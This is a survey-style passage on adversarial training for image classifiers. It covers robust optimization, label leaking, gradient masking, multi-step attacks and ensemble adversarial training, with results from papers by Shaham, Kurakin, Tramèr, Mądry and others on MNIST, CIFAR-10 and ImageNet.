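Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing the representation produced by the lower layers, rather than the image, during training. On MNIST, this gave 64.6% accuracy under the most effective attack, compared with 86.2% from perturbing the image. They found that a small change to the image grew much larger by the time it reached the upper layers, so training on small changes to the representation was not enough.

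### Training images as uncertain data

Shaham and colleagues reached the same objective through robust optimization, a field with roots in Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s. It deals with problems whose data are not known exactly. For example, a factory might use measured prices and capacities to choose the cheapest feasible production plan. If the measurements are slightly off, the plan could turn out to be expensive or impossible. Robust optimization therefore specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might take, and chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over that set.

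Shaham and colleagues treated each training image as uncertain, with a ball around it as its uncertainty set. They expected a network that is stable near its training images to make fewer ordinary mistakes, because many test images lie close to training images of the same class, and to resist adversarial examples better, because these also lie close to real images. They also cited known cases in which robust optimization and regularization are the same problem. For example, if an adversary may alter the data matrix of a least-squares problem by a limited amount, the worst-case solution minimizes the original error plus a multiple of the length of the coefficient vector. They thought this kind of link explained why adversarial training had improved accuracy on clean digits.

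Their algorithm alternates between moving every image in the batch one step up the linearized loss, with the parameters fixed, and moving the parameters one step down the loss, with the perturbed images fixed. Each update needs two forward and backward passes, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual. They also considered sets of allowed perturbations that are not balls. They showed that a set limited to the directions in which natural images vary led to an existing method for making networks ignore such variation. For more general sets, they suggested L-BFGS or projected gradient descent as the inner solver, but they used neither in their experiments.

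On MNIST, they collected 1,203 one-step adversarial examples, all of which fooled a baseline network with 99.09% clean accuracy. Some differed from the original digit in only one pixel. They then retrained the baseline separately with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, and the retrained networks classified 80.0%, 76.6% and 33.8% of the examples correctly, respectively. Clean accuracy rose each time, to as much as 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, a network retrained with ℓ∞ perturbations classified 65.0% of a similar collection of 1,712 examples correctly, and clean accuracy rose from 90.79% to 91.36%.

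Testing on a fixed collection of adversarial examples shows only that a new network has stopped making the old network's mistakes. Shaham and colleagues therefore also attacked each retrained network with FGSM, using its own gradients and a range of budgets, and found it much more resistant than the baseline. Mądry and colleagues objected to one of these results, an accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. At that budget, the adversary can turn every image into the same grey square, so a classifier would be right about one time in ten on a dataset with ten classes of roughly equal size.

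FGSM cannot find the grey square because it moves each pixel by the full 0.7, which takes the image to a corner of the ball. The 70% therefore measures the attack's failure. This argument doesn't apply to budgets below 0.5, but later evidence suggests that one-step tests were unreliable there too. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Both had an accuracy above 90% under FGSM and 0% under a multi-step attack.

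### The same mathematics as regularization

Lyu and colleagues began with the worst-case objective and turned it into a penalty. If the linearized solution replaces the inner maximum, what remains to be minimized is

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇xL‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. To this approximation, training on one-step adversarial examples is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around each image. FGSM corresponds to penalizing the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Lyu and colleagues preferred the ℓ2 version, which treats all directions alike. It reduced a maxout network's error on clean MNIST digits to 0.78%, against the 0.84% that Goodfellow and colleagues had reached with FGSM. For a convolutional version, the errors were 0.45% with ordinary training, 0.41% with FGSM and 0.39% with the ℓ2 version. The last two differ by two digits out of 10,000.

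They judged robustness by adding Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the ℓ2 version cut the convolutional network's error from 20.2% to 14.4%. From the effect of much weaker noise on linear classifiers, they estimated that adversarial examples very rarely arise by chance, and called warnings about the danger "somewhat over cautious". Their estimate is relevant to accidental corruption but is little guide to the risk from someone who chooses the perturbation deliberately.

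The penalty is awkward to train with because it contains a gradient with respect to the image, which must then be differentiated with respect to the parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) gave an efficient way to do this by back-propagation and described Huang and colleagues' method as an approximate form of such a penalty.

Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained only on FGSM versions of the images, with ε = 0.08 on MNIST. He wanted a regularizer that could replace dropout. In ordinary training, the loss and its gradient approach zero once the network fits the training images, but the perturbed images still produce a useful gradient. He suggested that this pushes the decision boundary away from each training image, much as a support vector machine maximizes its margin.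 A network with rectified linear units had an error of 0.78% on clean test digits, compared with 1.40% reported earlier for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the effect depended on how he preprocessed the images. Adversarial training reduced a convolutional network's error from 14.50% to 13.62% with one method, and increased it from 15.65% to 17.09% with another.

Nøkland tested robustness only on FGSM examples built on a different network. At ε = 0.25, these fooled an ordinary network on 22% of digits and an adversarially trained one on 4%. His algorithm is the same as Shaham and colleagues' with an ℓ∞ set, although he presented it as a way to improve generalization and they derived it from a worst-case objective.

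In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) defined adversarial perturbations without using labels. They measured how much a perturbation changes the network's output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Their "virtual" adversarial perturbation is the one within an ℓ2 ball that changes the output most, and training adds that change to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, training can also use unlabelled images.

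The divergence has its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for a step. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature instead. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is roughly ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the most damaging r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To find this direction without computing H, they start from a random direction, move a tiny distance along it, compute the gradient of the divergence there, and take that gradient as the new direction. They could repeat this, but one round proved enough. Under this approximation, r and −r give the same divergence, so the method may also push an image further into its own class. In the two-pixel example, an ℓ2 step of 0.2 towards the boundary gives a divergence of 0.024, and the opposite step gives 0.022. Ordinary adversarial training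 uses the label, so it would step only towards the boundary.

Miyato and colleagues tried to include the derivative of the perturbation with respect to θ, but it was so volatile that training went better without it. By the rule for differentiating a maximum, this term is zero at an exact maximum, which explains why they lost nothing by ignoring it.

With all the MNIST labels, virtual adversarial training had an error of 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations, 0.79% with ℓ∞ perturbations and 1.11% for ordinary training. With only 100 labelled digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones, it reduced the error from 22.0% to 2.3%, though another method, the ladder network, reached 1.1%. Miyato and colleagues reported no accuracy on attacked images. A later version, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), reported the best results of the time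 for learning from partly labelled data on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Huang and colleagues showed in an appendix that the worst-case objective is an unusual regularizer. If a straight line can separate two classes, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss. An adversary that can move each point by up to ε changes this only if ε is large enough. For example, suppose one point at 0.5 is in class A and another at −0.5 is in class B. With ε = 0.4, the adversary cannot bring the points together, and the weight still grows without limit. With ε = 0.6, it can push each point past the other, and the best weight is 0, which gives both classes a probability of one half whatever the input.

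### Priority and what was missing

Mądry and colleagues traced min-max formulations to Wald and acknowledged that Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues had considered a version for adversarial training. They claimed to be the first to reach their levels of robustness against such a broad set of attacks, but did not claim to have invented the objective. Those 2015 papers therefore deserve credit for stating the objective for neural networks, and Huang and colleagues also deserve credit for showing how to compute its gradient.

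The difference was mainly in the inner maximization problem. Shaham and colleagues called the exact maximum intractable in general and ruled out a full optimization at every training step as impractical. Lyu and colleagues noted that even for linear regression, finding the worst perturbation means maximizing a convex function, which is hard. These concerns were reasonable, but none of the groups tried several steps to see how much higher the loss would go. Since they also tested with one-step attacks or noise, their experiments could not have revealed how far they fell short of the maximum loss.

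Network size is a less clear-cut difference. Shaham and colleagues' MNIST network had convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, as did the network that Mądry and colleagues made robust, but its next layer had 200 units instead of 1,024. The 2015 papers did not examine how robustness depends on size, whereas Mądry and colleagues made this a central question and used a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider than the standard one. They also used a stronger inner solver, which on MNIST took 40 gradient steps on each image per parameter update, compared with one step in the 2015 methods.

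## One-step adversarial training at ImageNet scale, and the discovery of label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (ICLR 2017). They used one-step attacks to limit computation. Their training ran for about 150,000 steps of 1,600 images each, or 240 million images, and they attacked half of these. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as training on an image. A one-step attack on half the images therefore takes about 1.5 times the computation of training without attacks, and a 20-step attack would take 11 times.

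### The training recipe

The network was Inception v3, a convolutional network designed for ImageNet. Fifty machines trained it together, each processing 32 images per step. Each machine replaced 16 of its images with adversarial versions made with the network's current parameters. The 2014 method had instead used both the original and the adversarial version of every image.

For a batch of m images, of which k are adversarial, the loss was

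(sum of the losses on clean images + λ × sum of the losses on adversarial images) / ((m − k) + λk).

With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the denominator is 20.8, so the clean images have 77% of the total weight and the adversarial ones 23%, compared with 50% each in 2014. The table gives the top-1 accuracy Kurakin and colleagues measured with different numbers of adversarial images in the batch, using the same attack in training and testing.

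| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch were enough to raise accuracy under attack by 36 percentage points without reducing clean accuracy. Above 16 adversarial images per batch, accuracy under attack hardly rose and clean accuracy kept falling. Huang and colleagues had replaced the whole batch with adversarial images in 2015, but they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy.

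Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at a single value of ε resisted only perturbations of that size. They therefore drew a new ε for each image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Small values were the most common, and about 72% of the draws were below 8.

They also recommended batch normalization, which the small networks in the first adversarial training experiments had not used. They considered it important for every batch to contain both clean and adversarial images, so that the network normalized both kinds with the same mean and variance. Xie and colleagues later concluded the opposite and gave each kind its own normalization layers, though their aim was to raise accuracy on clean images.

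Kurakin and colleagues used only clean images for the first 10,000 training steps, which let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. This delay did not significantly change the results, but delaying adversarial examples for up to 40,000 steps lowered accuracy under large perturbations by as much as four percentage points.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues first had to choose a one-step attack for training. FGSM raises the loss for the true label. The main alternative was to lower the loss for a wrong label, and they chose the label y_LL that the network considers least likely for the clean image:

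x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y_LL)).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already used this target in a multi-step attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Many ImageNet classes are so similar that an attack on the true label may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so targeting it produces more serious mistakes, such as labeling a dog an airplane.

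They trained one network on each attack and tested it with the same attack. The table gives the top-1 accuracies.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The network trained on FGSM was 12 points more accurate on adversarial images at ε = 8 than on clean images. It must therefore have misclassified at least 6,000 of the 50,000 test images before the attack and classified them correctly after it. An attack is supposed to make images harder to classify, so this accuracy can't measure robustness. Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. They defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies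 a corresponding one made without it.

They believed that the network had learned to recognize the change FGSM makes. The attack needs the true label to compute its gradient, so the direction it moves the pixels depends on that label. In the two-pixel classifier from the background section, FGSM always lowers the first pixel and raises the second when the true label is A, and does the reverse when it is B. A network that could detect which change was made would therefore know the label without using the original image.

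A model can't tell the change apart from the image when there are only two pixels, but it can when there are many. Suppose someone gives each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. For an unaltered digit, this total has a standard deviation of at most 28. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raises the total by 196 if it moves every pixel in the direction of its sign, and lowers it by 196 if it moves every pixel in the opposite direction. The same accumulation of small changes lets an attacker fool a linear classifier. In a deep network, the pattern differs between images and is harder to recognize, but training rewards the network for learning it, because the images that carry it come with the correct label.

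An attack towards the least likely class doesn't have this problem. The network picks that class from the clean image alone, so the change adds no information about the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with attacks that didn't use the true label. They also found none with multi-step attacks, presumably because the changes those attacks make are more varied and harder to predict. Other one-step attacks that used the true label also leaked it, but less than FGSM did.

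Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. They suggested replacing the true label with the one the network predicts, or using the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, as Miyato and colleagues had done. The predicted label was much less useful in training. After 90,000 steps, networks trained on steps towards the least likely class or a random class had about 72% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16. A network trained on FGSM with the predicted label had 40.0%, only slightly better than an ordinary network's 36.7%.

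They then went back to the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked the most labels at ε = 0.3, where it leaked 79 out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the network's error was higher on attacked digits than on clean ones at all seven values of ε they reported, from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Competing explanations of label leaking

Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained with FGSM at large ε. Their networks did badly on clean images and had no robustness to a multi-step attack. They attributed this to overfitting, because FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can learn to handle only those. This explanation is compatible with that of Kurakin and colleagues, since a network that reads labels from a pattern has also overfitted to that pattern.

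Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) gave a different explanation in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They saw accuracy on adversarial images exceed clean accuracy even when the attack did not use the true label. To find out why, they measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean CIFAR-10 image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In a network trained with the method of Kurakin and colleagues, the correlation fell as ε grew and became slightly negative for ε between 1 and 3. When the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation can make the image easier to classify.

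This could explain why accuracy sometimes rises with ε, as in both rows of the table above. But the evidence is thin, because Na and colleagues averaged over only 128 images and the correlation was barely below zero. The effect they observed without true labels is also not label leaking under the original definition, which requires an attack that uses true labels.

Training on steps towards the least likely class does not always prevent leaking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reported that networks trained on either FGSM or the least likely class had higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images. Starting the training attack from a random point near the image prevented this. The ImageNet results suggest a milder form of leaking. After 90,000 steps, the network trained on the least likely class had 76.3% accuracy on clean images and 76.2% under FGSM at ε = 8. A correct evaluation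 therefore depends on avoiding the true label in both the training and test attacks.

### The basic iterative method

A multi-step attack offered a more demanding test. Kurakin and colleagues had introduced the basic iterative method in their paper on the physical world. It applies FGSM many times with a small step α and computes a new gradient each time. Starting from the clean image, x₀ = x, each step gives

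x_{N+1} = Clip(x_N + α · sign(∇xL(θ, x_N, y))).

The clipping rule keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the range that an image file can store:

Clip(x′) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)).

Suppose ε = 8 and a pixel starts at 250. The rule lets it fall to 242 but rise only to 255. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards and the pixel moves by 1 at each step, it reaches 255 after five steps and stays there.

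Recomputing the gradient matters for pixels whose best direction changes during the attack. A pixel that starts at 100 might move up for six steps and down for the next four, ending at 102. FGSM would use only the first gradient and move the pixel to 108. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that multi-step attacks often produce finer changes than FGSM and don't always end on the border of the ball.

They set α = 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, and used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule of thumb allowed enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range while keeping the amount of computation manageable. A second version of the attack, the iterative least-likely-class method, uses the same steps and clipping but moves against the gradient of the loss for y_LL.

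The ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel separately, so clipping each one moves the image to the nearest point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues therefore described the method as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD). The CleverHans software library of attacks contains both methods. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) lists an optional random starting point as the additional setting for PGD.

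Kurakin and colleagues first ran these attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the top-1 accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32, when the noise began to destroy the image. The basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM for ε below 48. The attack that targeted the least likely class was the most effective, and made the network misclassify most images even at small ε. They limited their later experiments to ε of at most 16, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

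### What one-step training gained and what it missed

The table compares the top-1 accuracy of ordinary and adversarially trained Inception v3 networks under three attacks. Kurakin and colleagues did the adversarial training with the one-step attack towards the least likely class.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
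| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative method | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy at ε = 8 under the attack used in training from 27.2% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on one kind of one-step attack also helped against the other kinds that Kurakin and colleagues tried. Training on random noise didn't help, just as it hadn't on MNIST in 2014. A deeper network, with two more Inception blocks (groups of layers), did slightly better, reaching 75.6% accuracy at ε = 8 and losing 0.6 points of clean accuracy. Wider networks also benefited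 more from adversarial training.

Almost none of this robustness carried over to multi-step attacks. Under the multi-step attack that targets the least likely class, at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of the 50,000 images correctly and the ordinary one 0.7%. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε, by 2.7 points at ε = 16. That difference is too large to come from the choice of test images, though it could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

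The basic iterative method also missed many adversarial examples. At ε = 16, the ordinary network classified 25.9% of images correctly under this attack, but only 0.7% under the multi-step attack on the least likely class, which searched the same ball with the same number of steps. For at least 25% of the images, the basic iterative method therefore missed an adversarial example that existed in the ball. A multi-step attack can fall well short of the worst case, and the choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps.

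### Why one-step training still seemed useful

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that weakness against multi-step attacks might matter less in practice, because an attacker without access to the target's parameters has to rely on transfer, and multi-step examples transferred badly. They tested transfer with 1,000 images and four ImageNet networks, two of them copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting points. For each pair of networks, they counted how many of the images that fooled one also fooled the other at ε = 16.

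| Attack | Share that also fooled another network (top-1) |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 47% to 59% |
| Basic iterative method | 30% to 46% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | 9% to 15% |

Multi-step attacks were the hardest to resist, but they transferred least to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that these attacks may overfit to the parameters of one network. They concluded that the poor transfer gave adversarially trained networks indirect protection against attackers who did not know those parameters.

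They had seen a similar weakness when they printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Top-1 accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 16 was about 36% for both the original files and the photographs. For the multi-step attack on the least likely class, accuracy rose from 1.0% on the files to 60.0% on the photographs. Printing and photographing an image destroys fine changes more easily than coarse ones.

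The argument from transfer assumes that the adversarially trained network also resists one-step examples made on other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that it was much more vulnerable to these than expected, because training had caused gradient masking. The low transfer rates were also measured between ordinarily trained networks. Na and colleagues found that FGSM applied in many small steps transferred well between two adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, examples from one such network reduced another's accuracy to 28.5%, compared with 55.8% for examples from an ordinary network. An attacker who trains a substitute in the same way as the target can therefore recover much of the strength of a multi-step attack.

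Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training as the most secure defence then known. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) counted the scaling of adversarial training as one sign that defences were starting to catch up with attacks, though she thought attacks were still ahead.

### The failed attempt to train on multi-step examples

Kurakin and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of training on multi-step examples. They reported that this took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust and considerably reduced its clean accuracy. Their account is brief and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how close they came to robustness. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

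Mądry and colleagues reported the opposite result on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where training on multi-step examples produced networks that resisted them. Their experiments also gave some support to the guess about size. Very small MNIST networks trained against a multi-step attack learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training.

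The two sets of experiments differed in more than size. Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, whereas the ImageNet recipe gave clean images 77% of the weight. If Kurakin and colleagues kept that weighting in their multi-step experiments, their training loss rewarded robustness less, relative to clean accuracy, than Mądry's did. Kurakin and colleagues' largest ε was also twice the CIFAR-10 budget, and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that multi-step training on ImageNet later became possible, with some loss of clean accuracy.

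## Ensemble adversarial training and misleading gradients

Kurakin and colleagues had expected one-step adversarial training to protect their ImageNet network against transfer attacks. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, tested this by attacking the same network with one-step examples built on other networks. At ε = 16, it classified 73.4% of images correctly when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only 63.7% when the examples came from Inception v4, which had ordinary training. The transfer attack should not have been stronger, because it used less information about the target. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that training had mostly changed the network so that one-step attacks using its own gradients worked badly. To fix this, they took some of the training examples from other networks.

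### The degenerate solution

One-step training minimizes the loss at the single point the attack reaches, instead of the highest loss in the ball. Training can make that loss small by making the network robust, with a low loss everywhere in the ball. It can also bend the loss surface so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer leads to a high loss, and the attack reaches a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum. A flexible enough network can reach the lowest training loss either way, so the training loss alone doesn't show whether the network is robust.

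Suppose an image has one pixel, δ is the change to it, and ε = 1. Let the loss, measured relative to the loss at the original image, be

L(δ) = δ − 1.25δ².

The slope is 1 − 2.5δ, which is 1 at the original image, so FGSM moves the pixel the full distance to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 1 there, but L(1) = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the attacked image is easier to classify than the original. An attack that takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope each time stops at δ = 0.4, where the slope is 0. The loss there is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the highest anywhere between −1 and 1. If a rise of 0.1 is enough to change the label, an adversarial example exists and FGSM does not find it. Further training on the FGSM point would not remove this adversarial example, because the loss at the FGSM point is already low.

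To see whether this had happened on ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step loss on average, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception-ResNet v2, the figures were 17% and 8%. The one-step attack was therefore already a poor approximation of the multi-step attack on ordinary models, and training on one-step examples made the approximation worse.

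After adversarial training, the one-step and multi-step perturbations were also less similar in direction. For Inception v3, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished. The loss was steep near the image, but the gradient there poorly predicted the loss elsewhere in the ball.

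The examples had also become weaker against other networks. Inception v4 correctly classified 68.9% of the examples built on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 60.8% of those built on the ordinary one. This difference suggests that adversarial training had weakened the examples themselves, since Inception v3 learning to handle its training examples would not explain why Inception v4 was fooled less often. Tramèr and colleagues related this to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

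### Gradient masking and label leaking

This fault is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients mislead the attacker. Like label leaking, it makes one-step tests overstate the model's robustness, but here the perturbation need not give away the true label. The attack is weak because the gradient points to a place where the loss is low.

An attack that doesn't use the true label prevents label leaking but not gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues used the least likely class on ImageNet and the network's predicted class on MNIST instead of the true label, and found masking on both. Testing with adversarial examples made on another network can expose masking, as can an attack that doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image.

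A model can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones without label leaking. In the one-pixel example, the attack makes the image easier to classify without revealing anything about its label. The rise in accuracy that Na and colleagues saw under attacks that didn't use true labels therefore fits gradient masking better than label leaking.

### A random step before the gradient step

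If the loss is misleading only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇xL(θ, x′, y)).

N(0, I) is a list of random numbers, one per pixel, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They used α = ε/2. With ε = 16, each pixel first moves up or down by 8 at random, then by 8 in the direction the gradient gives at the new point. It ends 16 above its original value, 16 below it or back where it started. The attack still needs only one gradient.

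In the one-pixel example, the random step leads to 0.5 or −0.5. The slope is −0.25 at 0.5 and 2.25 at −0.5, so the gradient step of 0.5 returns to 0 in both cases. The loss there is 0, which is higher than FGSM's −0.25 but lower than the maximum of 0.2. In an image with many pixels, the two steps cancel for only some of them.

The table gives top-1 accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. Every attack aims at the least likely class, and all but one use the target network's own gradients.

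| Network and training | One step | One step, built on Inception v4 | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 30.4% | 56.2% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 73.4% | 63.7% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 49.3% | 62.0% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 78.6% | 69.0% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

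The random step strengthened the attack on all four networks, but by far the most on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On that network, the attack with the random step also did better than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's gradients near the image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This conclusion doesn't hold for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, on which two gradient steps did more damage.

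They found the same fault on MNIST at ε = 0.3. One convolutional network trained on FGSM examples was 95.7% accurate under FGSM but 59.4% accurate under R+FGSM. When they added a layer that dropped a random 20% of the pixels during training, the accuracies were 88.4% and 88.9%, so the gradient masking had largely disappeared. They thought dropping pixels made the training examples more varied. It helped their other MNIST networks only marginally, and earlier work had found that it hurts accuracy on ImageNet.

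An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. In 2020, other researchers got one-step training with random starts to work, with a different form of random step.

### Training on examples from fixed networks

Ensemble adversarial training keeps the one-step attack but uses several networks to generate the adversarial examples. The ensemble consists of the network being trained and a few pretrained networks whose parameters stay fixed. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues picked one member at random and replaced half of the images with adversarial examples built on it.

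Training a network doesn't change examples built on a separate, fixed network. In the one-pixel problem, suppose a fixed network supplies an example at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.19. Changing the loss near the original image will not move that example, so training has to lower the loss at δ = 0.5. The method relies on transfer, because an example built on another network is useful only if it also has a high loss on the network in training.

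The fixed networks need to compute their gradients only once for each training image, so the method could require less computation per batch than ordinary one-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues did not compute these gradients in advance, and they halved the number of images per machine to fit all the networks in memory. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for the earlier method.

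They also adapted a bound from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. It limits the gap between the average loss on the training attacks and the loss on a future transfer attack. The bound depends on how much training data there is, how flexible the network is and how much the future attack differs from the training attacks. This difference is small if the future attack would rank networks by robustness in roughly the same order as the training attacks do. Nobody can measure it for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

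On MNIST, they trained four architectures on FGSM examples and tested them with 12 transfer attacks, some one-step and some multi-step. The table gives accuracy under the most effective of the 12.

| Network | Own examples only | With one fixed network | With three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 89.2% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| B, convolutional, drops random pixels in training | 91.1% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
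| C, convolutional, bounded units | 70.7% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| D, fully connected | 67.5% | 61.4% | 70.2% |

Network C gained the most. Network B gained little, as expected if it had little masking to begin with. Network D did worse with one fixed network than with none, so the method does not reliably improve every architecture.

The ImageNet test used 20 transfer attacks built on three networks, separately and together. None of the three was used in training. The table gives top-1 accuracy, again at ε = 16.

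| Network | Training | Clean | One step, own gradients | Most effective transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
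| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training raised accuracy under the most effective transfer attack by about 7 points for both architectures and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third fixed network gained only 0.6 points for Inception v3 and lowered accuracy by 13 points against the network's own one-step examples, which then made up a smaller share of training. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only slightly from more varied examples.

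Gradient masking also decreased. The one-step attack reached 13% of the multi-step attack's loss on Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Two gradient steps were again more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain's competition on ImageNet-like images was a harder test, because the attacks came from people trying to win. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs that either altered images or classified them, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images. They set ε at 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images. Attackers could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

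The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, one of the organizers' baselines, came first of 70 defences in the first development round. It scored 95.3%, compared with 97.9% accuracy on the clean images. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, which let other teams compute its gradients. In the final round, it came 56th of 107 with 77.3%, and the most effective attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. Attacks had generally improved between rounds, so publication may not account for the whole drop. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which presents the winning attack, the team built its untargeted examples on eight networks at once, including three ensemble-trained ones. The attack adds a running total of earlier gradients to each new one, which makes the examples transfer better.

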